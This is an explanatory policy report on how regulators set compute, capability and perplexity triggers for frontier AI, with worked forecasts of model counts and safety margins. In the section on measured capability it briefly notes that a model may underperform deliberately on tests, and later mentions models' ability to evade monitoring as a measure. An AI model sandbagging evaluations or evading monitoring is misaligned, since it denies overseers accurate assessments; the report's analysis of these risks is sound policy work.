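# Setting regulatory triggers for AI when forecasts rest on a handful of frontier models

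## What triggers do and why so few models inform them

A regulatory trigger for artificial intelligence is a rule that imposes a duty on a developer once a measured quantity passes a stated level. The quantity is most often training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. Laws in the European Union and California already work this way, a New York law will do so from 1 January 2027, and several of the companies that build the most capable models have written comparable rules for themselves. Whoever writes such a rule has to set the level before most of the models it will govern exist.

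The US Congress faces that choice now. A draft bill by the AI company Anthropic was circulating there in October 2026. It classed models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, publicly asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier and warned that the draft would eventually cover much smaller firms, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He raised the point again on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed cutoff. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills as of 4 December. A compute threshold in any of them would apply to models that nobody has trained yet.

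### The levels now in law

Regulators worry about the danger level, the true capability at which safeguards must already be in place. That capability cannot be measured directly, so the law relies on a proxy for the risk, such as training compute or a test score. The trigger level is the value of the proxy at which the duty begins. It must be below the danger level because safeguards take time to build. The lead time is the months between noticing that a level is near and having safeguards in force, and the safety margin is the distance between the trigger level and the danger level.

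The EU's AI Act sets the lowest compute threshold of the three laws. Under *Article 51* of the European Commission's consolidated text, a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes it has them once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold.

The provider must first notify the Commission. The European Commission's *Article 52* gives it two weeks from when the model meets the condition or when it becomes known that the model will. A provider may therefore have to report a model before it has finished training it. *Recital 112*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, justifies early notice on the grounds that developers allocate computing well in advance. The provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may reject the argument.

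The provider then has heavier duties under *Article 55*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy. It must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the EU has been able to enforce them since August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

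California set its threshold ten times higher. SB 53, the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, as the law firm Alston & Bird notes. The statute, archived in AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers foundation models (broadly trained, general-purpose models) trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law applies to a company as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to exceed the threshold. The company must then publish a transparency report when it deploys the model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and comply with it.

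New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10^26 definition and revenue test. On 27 March 2026, Governor Hochul signed the amendments that brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, but it is not yet in force.

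Developers' own safety frameworks use capability thresholds instead. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) describes how OpenAI, for example, tests its models against "High" and "Critical" levels in biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. California's SB 53 now combines the two kinds of trigger. It uses compute to determine which developers must have a framework, and it requires a large developer's framework to say how the company defines its thresholds for catastrophic risk. The framework's requirements then depend on the model's measured capability.

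A "frontier model" is ordinarily an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far, so the label shifts as better models appear. California and New York give the term a fixed meaning, so a model trained with more than 10^26 operations remains a "frontier model" in law however many others have overtaken it. The EU had the shifting sense in mind, since its threshold of 10^25 FLOP was a first attempt "to capture the most advanced models", according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). If the leading models now stand near 10^27 FLOP, the EU threshold no longer picks out the most advanced ones. It could still be a sensible threshold for danger, because a model that could help someone build a weapon does not become harmless when a stronger one is released. A regulator has to know whether a threshold is meant to track the most advanced models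 or the dangerous ones before asking whether it is out of date.

### Three questions for a forecast

A trigger level set today has to suit future models, so every trigger depends on a forecast, whether stated or not. Regulators may have to forecast the answer to any of three questions.

An agency needs to know when the frontier will reach a given level if it has to hire evaluators, commission tests or write technical standards before then.

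A legislature that can reopen a rule only at set times needs to estimate how far capability will have moved by a given date. The review interval is the longest time allowed between two reassessments of a trigger, and the trigger's existing level has to remain suitable however much frontier capability grows in that time.

The number of models a trigger level catches determines the agency's workload and who bears the cost of compliance. That number depends on every developer with enough computing power, including those far behind the leaders. According to Rijo, by June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had found 33 publicly disclosed models of 10^25 FLOP or more, from 12 developers. Rijo adds that far fewer were above 10^26. The count is well over a year old, and the number can only have grown.

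The first two questions are closely tied. The highest capability reached so far never falls, so "the frontier reaches this level before December" and "the frontier stands above this level in December" describe the same event. The question about numbers is separate, and a good answer to it may be no help with the other two. Much of the dispute in Washington is between people concerned with different questions. Sacks objects to how many companies a 10^25 threshold would cover. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, bases the case for federal legislation on hazards such as biological attacks and loss of human control, so the pressing question for him is how soon models become capable of causing them.

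### Why the frontier leaves so little data

Forecasters answer the first two questions by fitting an equation to past models and extending it forward. This equation, called the statistical fit, is usually based on very little data.

Few companies work at the frontier. The Commission wrote in 2024 that "a handful of companies" developed the models with systemic risk. Epoch AI's count of 12 developers is larger because a model can pass 10^25 FLOP and still trail the leaders. Models from one developer or line of development also form a model family. They share methods and data, so a forecaster learns less from a second model in the family than from one outside it.

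Each company releases few models of this size. Epoch AI's list starts with GPT-4 in March 2023 and includes 33 models over 27 months, which is fewer than three per developer, or a little over one a year. The busiest companies release them faster than that average suggests, since some developers joined late. But only models that set a new high when they appeared are useful for forecasting the frontier, and most of the 33 cannot have done so.

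Developers also choose what to disclose. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry, and California's legislature stated in SB 53 that some developers' reporting was inconsistent and insufficient. The statute only partly fixes this. Developers' transparency reports must include details such as the release date, languages and intended uses, and large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results. The reports need not include training compute or full test scores, and companies may redact trade secrets. For models in internal use, large developers send summaries of their risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. A regulator may therefore have a few more data points than outside forecasters, but hardly an order of magnitude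 more.

Tests also become less informative as models improve. A test scored out of 100 percent can distinguish a model that scores 40 from one that scores 60. Once the leading models all score in the high nineties, a large gain in ability may raise the score by only a point, and a few faulty questions can hide that gain. Test makers then introduce a harder test, but older models may have no scores on it, and some are no longer available to test, so the series starts again with two or three results.

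### Why the best estimate is not enough

Compute is an input to a model. A common measure of the resulting capability is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. A model with a time horizon of 8 hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person a full working day. The evaluation group METR publishes the best-known measurements.

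Time horizons and training compute both tend to grow by multiplication, so we can conveniently count their growth in doublings, on a base-2 logarithmic scale. Going from 8 hours to 16 is one doubling, and so is going from 16 to 32. The doubling time is the number of months one doubling takes. The tenfold gap between the European and Californian levels is 3.3 doublings, and the hundredfold gap between 10^25 and 10^27 is 6.6.

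Suppose the best model today has a time horizon of 8 hours. A forecaster's point estimate, or single best estimate, is that this horizon will double three times in the next 12 months. The forecaster also gives an 80 percent prediction interval of two to four doublings. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a future observation with a stated probability. In this case, the forecaster sees a 10 percent chance of fewer than two doublings and a 10 percent chance of more than four, so two and four are the 10 percent and 90 percent quantiles. A quantile is the value that the outcome stays below with the stated probability. Three doublings is the 50 percent quantile, or median.

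| Pace of growth (invented figures) | Doublings in 12 months | Doubling time | Time horizon after 12 months | Months until 64 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (10 percent quantile) | 2 | 6 months | 32 hours | 18 |
| Best estimate (median) | 3 | 4 months | 64 hours | 12 |
| Fast (90 percent quantile) | 4 | 3 months | 128 hours | 9 |

If the danger level is 64 hours and the lead time is 12 months, a trigger level of 8 hours, three doublings below the danger level, seems to leave exactly enough time. On the best estimate, the frontier will go from 8 hours to 64 in exactly 12 months, so the duty would begin today and the safeguards would come into force just as models become dangerous.

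That plan fails about half the time. Growth is as likely to exceed the median forecast as to fall short of it, so there is an even chance that models pass 64 hours before the safeguards are ready. In the fast case, they pass it three months early. The forecast is unbiased, but over many such forecasts, even unbiased ones would underestimate growth half the time. A more precise forecast would shorten the delay when the safeguards come late, but it would not make them late less often.

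Averaging the possible outcomes in hours helps only a little. If growth, measured in doublings, follows a bell curve, the average time horizon after 12 months is about 74 hours, because the fast cases pull it above the 64-hour median. The frontier would still exceed 74 hours about 39 percent of the time.

To reduce the risk of being late to one in ten, the regulator has to allow for the fast case with a safety margin of four doublings. That puts the trigger level at 4 hours, which the best model in the example has already passed.

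Regulators can err by acting too late or by acting needlessly. They act needlessly when they impose duties on models that pose no serious danger, or impose them long before they are useful. The legislature acknowledged both errors in SB 53's findings. It wanted to alert the public to serious risks "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but accepted that those companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and warrant further legislation. In New York, Hochul complained that the original RAISE Act would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Lowering the trigger level reduces the chance of acting late but increases the chance of acting needlessly. In the example, lowering it from 8 hours to 4 cuts the chance of being late from one in two to one in ten. Developers will then have paid for safeguards that are ready four months before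 anyone needs them if growth follows the best estimate, and a year before if growth is slow.

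## Choosing what the trigger should measure

Raising a trigger level means fewer needless duties but more late ones, and lowering it does the reverse. A proxy that follows danger more closely reduces both errors, so a regulator should choose what to measure before setting the level. No available measure has all the properties a regulator would want. Ideally, developers would know the quantity before training begins, since some precautions, such as guarding the model against theft, must be in place by then. Outsiders could verify it, and it would rise and fall with the risk, even several years after the law passed.

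### Training compute and training cost

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) made the case for compute soon after the US and the EU first wrote it into their rules. Developers plan large training runs carefully, so they can estimate the compute before they start. Outsiders can also check the figure. An Nvidia A100 running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations, so a run of 10^25 operations takes at least 53,000 chip-weeks on A100s, which a cloud provider can count without seeing the developer's code or data. Evasion is discouraged because a developer who uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model.

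Compute's weakness as a trigger is its indirect link to risk. More compute lowers a model's loss (its average error in predicting text), lower loss usually brings more capability, and more capability usually brings more risk, but each of these links is loose. Heim and Koessler therefore called compute a "very crude proxy" and recommended it only as a first filter. A developer whose model crossed the threshold would have to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks, and the results would determine which safeguards the model needed. Some precautions could begin at the compute threshold, provided the developer could drop them if they proved unnecessary.

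Training cost might appeal to a legislature that wants to spare small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26, assuming cheap chip rental. But the cost depends on discounts and on how efficiently the developer uses its chips, so it is harder to audit than a count of operations. A fixed dollar threshold would also become outdated faster, because the compute that a dollar buys was doubling every 2.1 years, which would let ever larger models fit under it.

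### How compute loses touch with capability

Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives estimates of this progress ranging from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. Suppose a legislature sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP because a dangerous capability takes that much compute at the time. Two years later, developers could reach the same capability with about 3 × 10^25 FLOP if progress is slow and with less than 4 × 10^24 if it is fast. Even a threshold of 10^25, a tenth of the original, would cover such a model only if progress is slow.

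Lowering the threshold every year would keep pace with improvements in methods, but it would also draw in more small developers. Heim and Koessler also saw reasons to raise the threshold. Regulators may learn that the models above it are harmless, or society may get better at coping with what those models can do.

Later stages of training complicate a compute trigger more. A model first learns to predict text (pre-training), then attempts tasks and receives rewards for success (reinforcement learning). Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute. At the time, fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent more compute, and they doubted that such enhancements would let a model match one pre-trained on orders of magnitude more.

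That advice is now outdated. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), from a Japanese news site, reports figures that Anthropic published this December. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a clearly better pre-training loss than its o3 (0.876 against 0.902, where lower is better), yet o3 scored 149 on a capability index and GPT-4.5 only 137. Reinforcement learning more than made up for o3's weaker pre-training. California, New York and the EU count compute used in later training, which helps, but a small amount of well-used compute can still produce a large gain.

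None of these laws covers the compute used to run a model after training. A model gives better results when it has more compute to work through a problem, so its capability can rise after launch without new training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites both this effect and reinforcement learning as reasons not to tie rules to pre-training compute.

### How many models a fixed threshold covers

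A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, April 2025) forecasts how many more, starting from an estimate that the total compute used for AI will grow 4.1-fold a year. That estimate is a weighted average of two growth rates, with the second given three times the weight of the first. Training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023, and another forecaster, Dean, expected AI computing to grow 3.4-fold a year.

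They then assumed that 40 percent of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. They also assumed that the largest run each year would take between 5 and 50 percent of the training compute, and that models within a factor of ten of that run would together take about 90 percent. They drew models of each size until the compute ran out, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

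| Total models released by the end of | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) | 2 (0 to 5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) | 10 (1 to 20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | 27 (9 to 56) |

*Medians from Kumar and Manning, with 90 percent prediction intervals in brackets.*

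Their test of the method is weaker than it looks. The method's 90 percent intervals contained every actual count from 2020 to 2023, but they had chosen the inputs using data from those same years. The method also gave 23 models above 10^25 by the end of 2024, close to the 24 Epoch AI had found, but they had fixed the size of that year's largest model at its known value.

Later counts are consistent with the forecast so far. Kumar and Manning cite about 30 models above 10^25 and two above 10^26 in April 2025, and Epoch AI's count above 10^25 had reached 33 by June. That count rose from 24 to 33 in about half a year, and the same pace would bring it to roughly 42 by the end of 2025, close to the forecast's median of 45. The recent estimate that the leading models are near 10^27 is also consistent with the forecast of zero to five models above that level by the end of 2026. These are weak checks,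 since the 2025 counts were made within weeks of the forecast. The 2026 figures are due this month. The European Commission could check them better than most, because providers must notify it of models above 10^25, although it would have to account for models not offered in Europe.

Epoch AI published its own forecast five weeks after Kumar and Manning. It estimated the size of the largest training run from investment, chip performance and training time, then assumed the year's models would be distributed below it as in past years. Its median scenario has about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, compared with Kumar and Manning's 24. Both forecasts draw on the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate data.

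The Epoch AI forecast and Kumar and Manning's differ more in their uncertainty. Epoch AI's conservative and aggressive scenarios give 10 and 80 models at the start of 2027, a wider range than Kumar and Manning's 12 to 38. By 2030, Epoch AI's three scenarios give 61, 235 and 528. Kumar and Manning assumed that trends would continue and varied the inputs around them. Epoch AI also considered a world in which investment stalls and the largest computing cluster costs $30 billion in 2030, and one in which it costs $1 trillion. An agency deciding how many staff it might need should plan with Epoch AI's wider range.

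Even that range may be too low for some laws. Epoch AI counts only models trained from scratch, so it treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which was built from V3, as one model. A law that counts each variant separately would cover more models. The database also misses many models far behind the frontier. At least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 FLOP by May 2025, and Epoch AI classed only 156 of them as notable. A fixed threshold falls further behind the frontier every year, so the undercount will grow.

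### Thresholds that move with the frontier

A relative threshold avoids the growing caseload. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that covers any new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 such models a year from 2025 to 2028. The totals in the table above are cumulative, so they aren't directly comparable with these annual figures. The comparable median forecast for the fixed 10^25 threshold is about 48 new models a year by 2028.

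The steady number follows almost directly from their assumptions. Call the year's total training compute *T* and the largest run's share of it *s*, so that the largest run uses *sT*. Models within a factor of ten of it use about 0.9*T* between them. If their sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, they average about 0.39*sT* each. The number of models is then

0.9*T* ÷ 0.39*sT* ≈ 2.3 ÷ *s*.

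The total cancels out, so the caseload depends on the industry's concentration, not its size. With *s* at 16 percent, near the middle of Kumar and Manning's range, the formula gives 14 models. With *s* at 5 percent it gives 46, and at 50 percent about 5. That is why their 90 percent intervals for a single year range from 6 models to 35. The actual counts for 2020 to 2023 were 7, 19, 16 and 11. "Stable" here means that the caseload has no trend, but an agency would still have busy years.

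A relative rule can also exempt dangerous models. Suppose the largest training run today uses 10^27 FLOP and the threshold is a tenth of that, or 10^26. If the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, as in Epoch AI's median scenario, the threshold will be about 2 × 10^27 in two years, and a new model trained with 10^27 FLOP would be exempt. But two years of better methods would make that model as capable as one that takes between 3 × 10^27 and 3 × 10^28 FLOP to train today, and so more capable than any model that now exists. If frontier models are still harmless, on the other hand, the rule burdens the leading developers needlessly.

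Relative thresholds are still well suited to watching for abilities that nobody has seen before, because the newest models are the most likely to have them and regulators need to look at those models first. A regulator that already knows which capability it fears needs a fixed reference point instead.

Brundage and colleagues measure distance from the frontier in time. They define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems that perform no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability tests, so the bar is in effect the best performance of 12 months ago. This usefully measures results instead of inputs, but the number of systems covered depends on the pace of progress. Many systems clear the bar when progress is fast, because last year's best is far below this year's, and very few do when progress stalls, at least until competitors catch up. Brundage and colleagues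 acknowledge this problem and also point out that a specialized system could be dangerous in one field but score too poorly on general tests to be covered. Like a relative compute threshold, the definition also drops models as the frontier advances, even though they have become no safer.

### Measured capability

Capability tests come closest to measuring what regulators care about, but nobody can test a model before training it, and Heim and Koessler considered forecasts of test results unreliable. Small changes in a question's wording can change the answer. Testers can show that a model has an ability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one. Developers may choose convenient tests or train a model to score badly, and a model may underperform deliberately. An outside body needs expertise and access to the model to check any of this.

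Tests also become less useful as models approach the highest achievable score. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, dates from 2020, when the best model scored 43.9 percent, according to Understanding AI. GPT-4 reached 86.4 percent by 2023, but GPT-4.1 scored only 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93 percent, and a trigger set at 95 percent would never have applied to anyone.

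### The dispute over perplexity

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) for using perplexity, which does not depend on a list of questions, to compare developers' models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers divide the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and record the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that came next. The average of −log *p* is the loss, or log-perplexity, so a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2.

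GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). A later model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. He proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how smart AI gets, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

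Models could reach the next limit soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that log-perplexity in OpenAI's data fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agreed with Pachocki on the need for pacing but disagreed about the measure. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December and called loss "an excellent research tool", but gave three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Loss misses gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can shift it by changing the training or the format of the evaluation. According to oaoage's account of the argument, a limit on loss would also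 push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous route. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost identical losses but scored 127 and 149 on the capability index. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

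Perplexity per token is also hard to compare between companies. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose one model has a total loss of 900 on a passage it splits into 1,000 tokens, an average of 0.90 per token. A second model with the same total loss that splits the passage into 1,300 tokens averages 0.69. In this invented case, the difference in tokenization puts the second model inside Pachocki's window. Measuring loss per character would remove this distortion, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, thought a third party could easily build a shared test set.

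Deliberate gaming would be harder to stop. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. Developers could also keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, then advance very quickly once it was lifted or broken. Larsen and colleagues still supported the proposal as one part of a wider set of limits.

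Kaplan has the stronger case against perplexity as the only measure. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov used open-weight models, which anyone can download, to estimate how much capability grows without better pre-training. At a fixed perplexity, their capability rose 52 percent as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the leading closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov considers far from certain, their capability would keep growing under a perplexity limit at between a third and three-quarters of the current pace. A regulator relying on that limit alone would delay models passing the danger level but not prevent it.

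### A cheap filter followed by a capability test

Compute figures are available early and capability tests are informative, so the sensible design uses both. Regulators in other fields also use a simple threshold to decide when a fuller assessment is needed. In ecological risk assessments, the US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether contaminants exceed a set concentration before carrying out a fuller study. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the Union.

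Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 models exceed a compute threshold and 10 of them are dangerous. A capability test that is right nine times out of ten would flag 9 of the dangerous models and 9 of the 90 harmless ones. The expensive duties would then apply to 18 models instead of 100. The test would miss one dangerous model, and any below the threshold would go untested. The threshold should therefore be low, and the duties it triggers should be light. Incident reporting can apply to all 100 models, and the regulator should be able to designate a model below the threshold, as the European Commission can.

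The agency also needs enough testers. With a filter at 10^25 FLOP, Kumar and Manning's figures imply about 48 new models to test in 2028 on the median forecast and 105 on the high one. An agency that hires for 48 would have about an even chance of being short of staff. Raising the filter would reduce the workload, but the agency would miss more of the models that reach dangerous capability with little compute. For a regulator whose main concern is dangerous capability, hiring more testers is better than raising the filter.

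| What the trigger measures | Known before training? | Can outsiders verify it? | Link to risk | How it goes stale | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed level of training compute | Yes | Yes, from chip use | Loose | Better methods weaken the link; caseload grows | Early notice |
| Training cost | Roughly | With difficulty | Looser than compute | Cheaper chips and better methods | Sparing small firms |
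| Measured capability | No | With access and expertise | Closest | Models outgrow the tests | Deciding on safeguards |
| Compute relative to the largest run | Yes, if the largest run is public | Yes, from chip use | Follows novelty | Drifts away from any fixed danger | Watching new models |
| Performance within 12 months of the best | No | With access and expertise | Follows novelty | Scope changes with the pace of progress | Choosing whom to audit |
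| Perplexity | No | With a shared test set and auditors | Moderate; misses later training | Reinforcement learning weakens the link | One limit among several |
| Compute filter, then capability test | The filter, yes | The filter easily, the test with access | Close for models above the filter | Both parts need updating | Duties aimed at dangerous capability |

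## Counting the independent evidence and getting more of it

A regulator who uses training compute to decide which models need a capability test has to estimate how capable a model trained with a given amount of compute is likely to be. That estimate requires models whose training compute and test scores are both available. Before fitting a trend line, a forecaster should therefore put the evidence in a table, with a row for each model and columns for its developer, release date, training compute, test score, test version and who ran the test. The table makes it easy to see gaps and repetitions that a trend line would hide.

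### What the public record contains

Costa (2026) did an audit of this kind in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, using public evidence up to 12 August 2026. Costa had planned to forecast when AI would reach certain milestones, but found that the data could not support the analysis without strong assumptions. The audit covers 62 selected systems, including 35 open-weight systems and 27 closed ones, whose developers keep the trained models to themselves.

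| Systems in Costa's sample | With a compute estimate | With a METR time horizon | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 closed | 8 | 26 | 7 |
| 35 open-weight | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| All 62 | 43 | 26 | 7 |

Compute figures are missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems in the sample, including every one released in 2026. A forecaster who wants to relate compute to time horizon therefore has seven data points, none from 2026.

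The split between the two groups is suspiciously clean. Costa chose systems partly because they had the records needed for the original forecast, and all 62 have at least one of the two figures, so the sample may exaggerate how completely open-weight developers disclose compute. The count of seven is less likely to result from this selection, since someone looking for systems with both figures would have had every reason to include them.

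The zero for open-weight models also needs qualifying, because Costa used only the version of METR's test introduced in January 2026. The update log of METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking, among others, as additions to the previous version in 2025.

Costa also counted the sources of 71 substantive quantitative results, most of them test scores, and found that 52 (73.2 percent) came from METR's time-horizon programme. We can measure this concentration by squaring each source's share, adding the squares and dividing one by the total. METR contributes 0.732² = 0.536 and the 15 other sources bring the sum to 0.542, so the results are as concentrated as if they came from 1 ÷ 0.542 = 1.85 equally represented sources. The 52 METR results also appear to be two time horizons for each of 26 systems, one at 50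 percent success and one at 80 percent, and METR takes both from the same fitted curve.

A second source of evidence can change an estimate a great deal. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's time horizons with figures OpenAI and Google had released about their internal work. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, a gap of at least five doublings. Much of that gap probably reflects messier tasks inside the companies, so the two sets of figures hardly measure the same thing. But a regulator who cares about real research work and relies on METR's test alone could be off by five doublings, more than the entire safety margin of four doublings in the earlier example.

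Costa's audit uses a sample that one author chose and that omits at least four known systems. The audit's percentages describe that sample, not all frontier releases. It also covers only public data. Developers hold much denser records, which a regulator with legal powers could ask for.

### When the test changes

Forecasts often have to combine scores from two versions of a test. METR (2026) enlarged its test from 170 tasks to 228 in January and doubled the number that take people eight hours or more. Costa used seven systems tested on both versions to check whether the two share a scale. Costa fitted a straight line that predicts a system's time horizon on the new version from its time horizon on the old one, with both expressed in doublings. A slope of 1 would mean that the versions differ only by a constant factor, so growth rates would be the same on both.

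The slope was 1.206, with a 95 percent interval of 1.021 to 1.390. Three doublings on the old test therefore correspond to about 3.6 on the new one (3.1 to 4.2 across the interval). METR's own comparison also shows faster growth on the new test. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57 and 35 percent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, which raises the rate from 2.2 doublings a year to 2.8. The two trends use slightly different sets of models, but most of the apparent speed-up comes from the change of test.

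The slope depends heavily on those two versions of GPT-4. A line fitted to the seven pairs of readings that METR published in January has a slope of 1.26, a little above Costa's figure. Without the two GPT-4 versions, the other five systems give a slope of 1.03, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.6 to 1.5. Costa left out one system at a time and always got a slope between 1.126 and 1.275, but that check cannot detect dependence on two systems together.

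Both GPT-4 readings also fall in a range where a small change in the mix of tasks can move a model's time horizon a long way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises across this range, from tasks that take people 2 minutes to tasks that take them 30. The choice of scale affects results on other tests too. Costa compared six systems on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, and got a slope of 1.31 on raw percentages but 0.98 on a logit scale, which stretches out differences near 0 and 100 percent.

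The evidence that METR's new test shows more doublings than the old one for the same progress is therefore suggestive but thin, and a regulator should use the whole interval for the slope instead of picking 1 or 1.206. A safety margin of four doublings on the old test becomes 4.8 on the new one at the best estimate, with a range of 4.1 to 5.6 across the interval. If the regulator leaves the margin at four and the slope is 1.206, it equals only 3.3 doublings on the old test. That covers 10 months of a 12-month lead time in the fast case of the earlier example, which has four doublings a year.

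The link will already need redoing. METR warned in May that readings above 16 hours were unreliable on the current test. Its next update appeared in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

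### Why fifteen models can carry the information of two

If a forecaster has 15 complete rows, all from one version of the test, they are still not 15 independent observations. Developers copy one another's methods and train on much of the same public text, and a developer's new model often builds on its last one. A flawed task also distorts every score that depends on it.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors correlate, and more strongly when the models share a developer or base architecture or are individually more accurate, so frontier models' errors may be especially correlated. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports on 15 small models that estimated unknown quantities. The errors of any two models correlated at about 0.65 on measures that limit the influence of extreme questions, and errors were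 not distinguishably more alike within model families than across them. Combining models from different developers may therefore add less new evidence than a forecaster would hope.

The standard correction is the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be as informative as the correlated ones. Take *n* readings whose errors all have variance σ², with a correlation of *r* between any two. The variance of their average is

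σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n*.

An average of *m* independent readings has variance σ² ÷ *m*. The two are equal when

*m* = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With 15 models and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 15 ÷ 8, or about 1.9.

| Number of models | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 15 | 15 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 50 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

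The effective number never exceeds 1 ÷ *r*, however many models we add. At a correlation of 0.5, going from 15 models to 50 barely raises it. A few observations that are less correlated would help far more.

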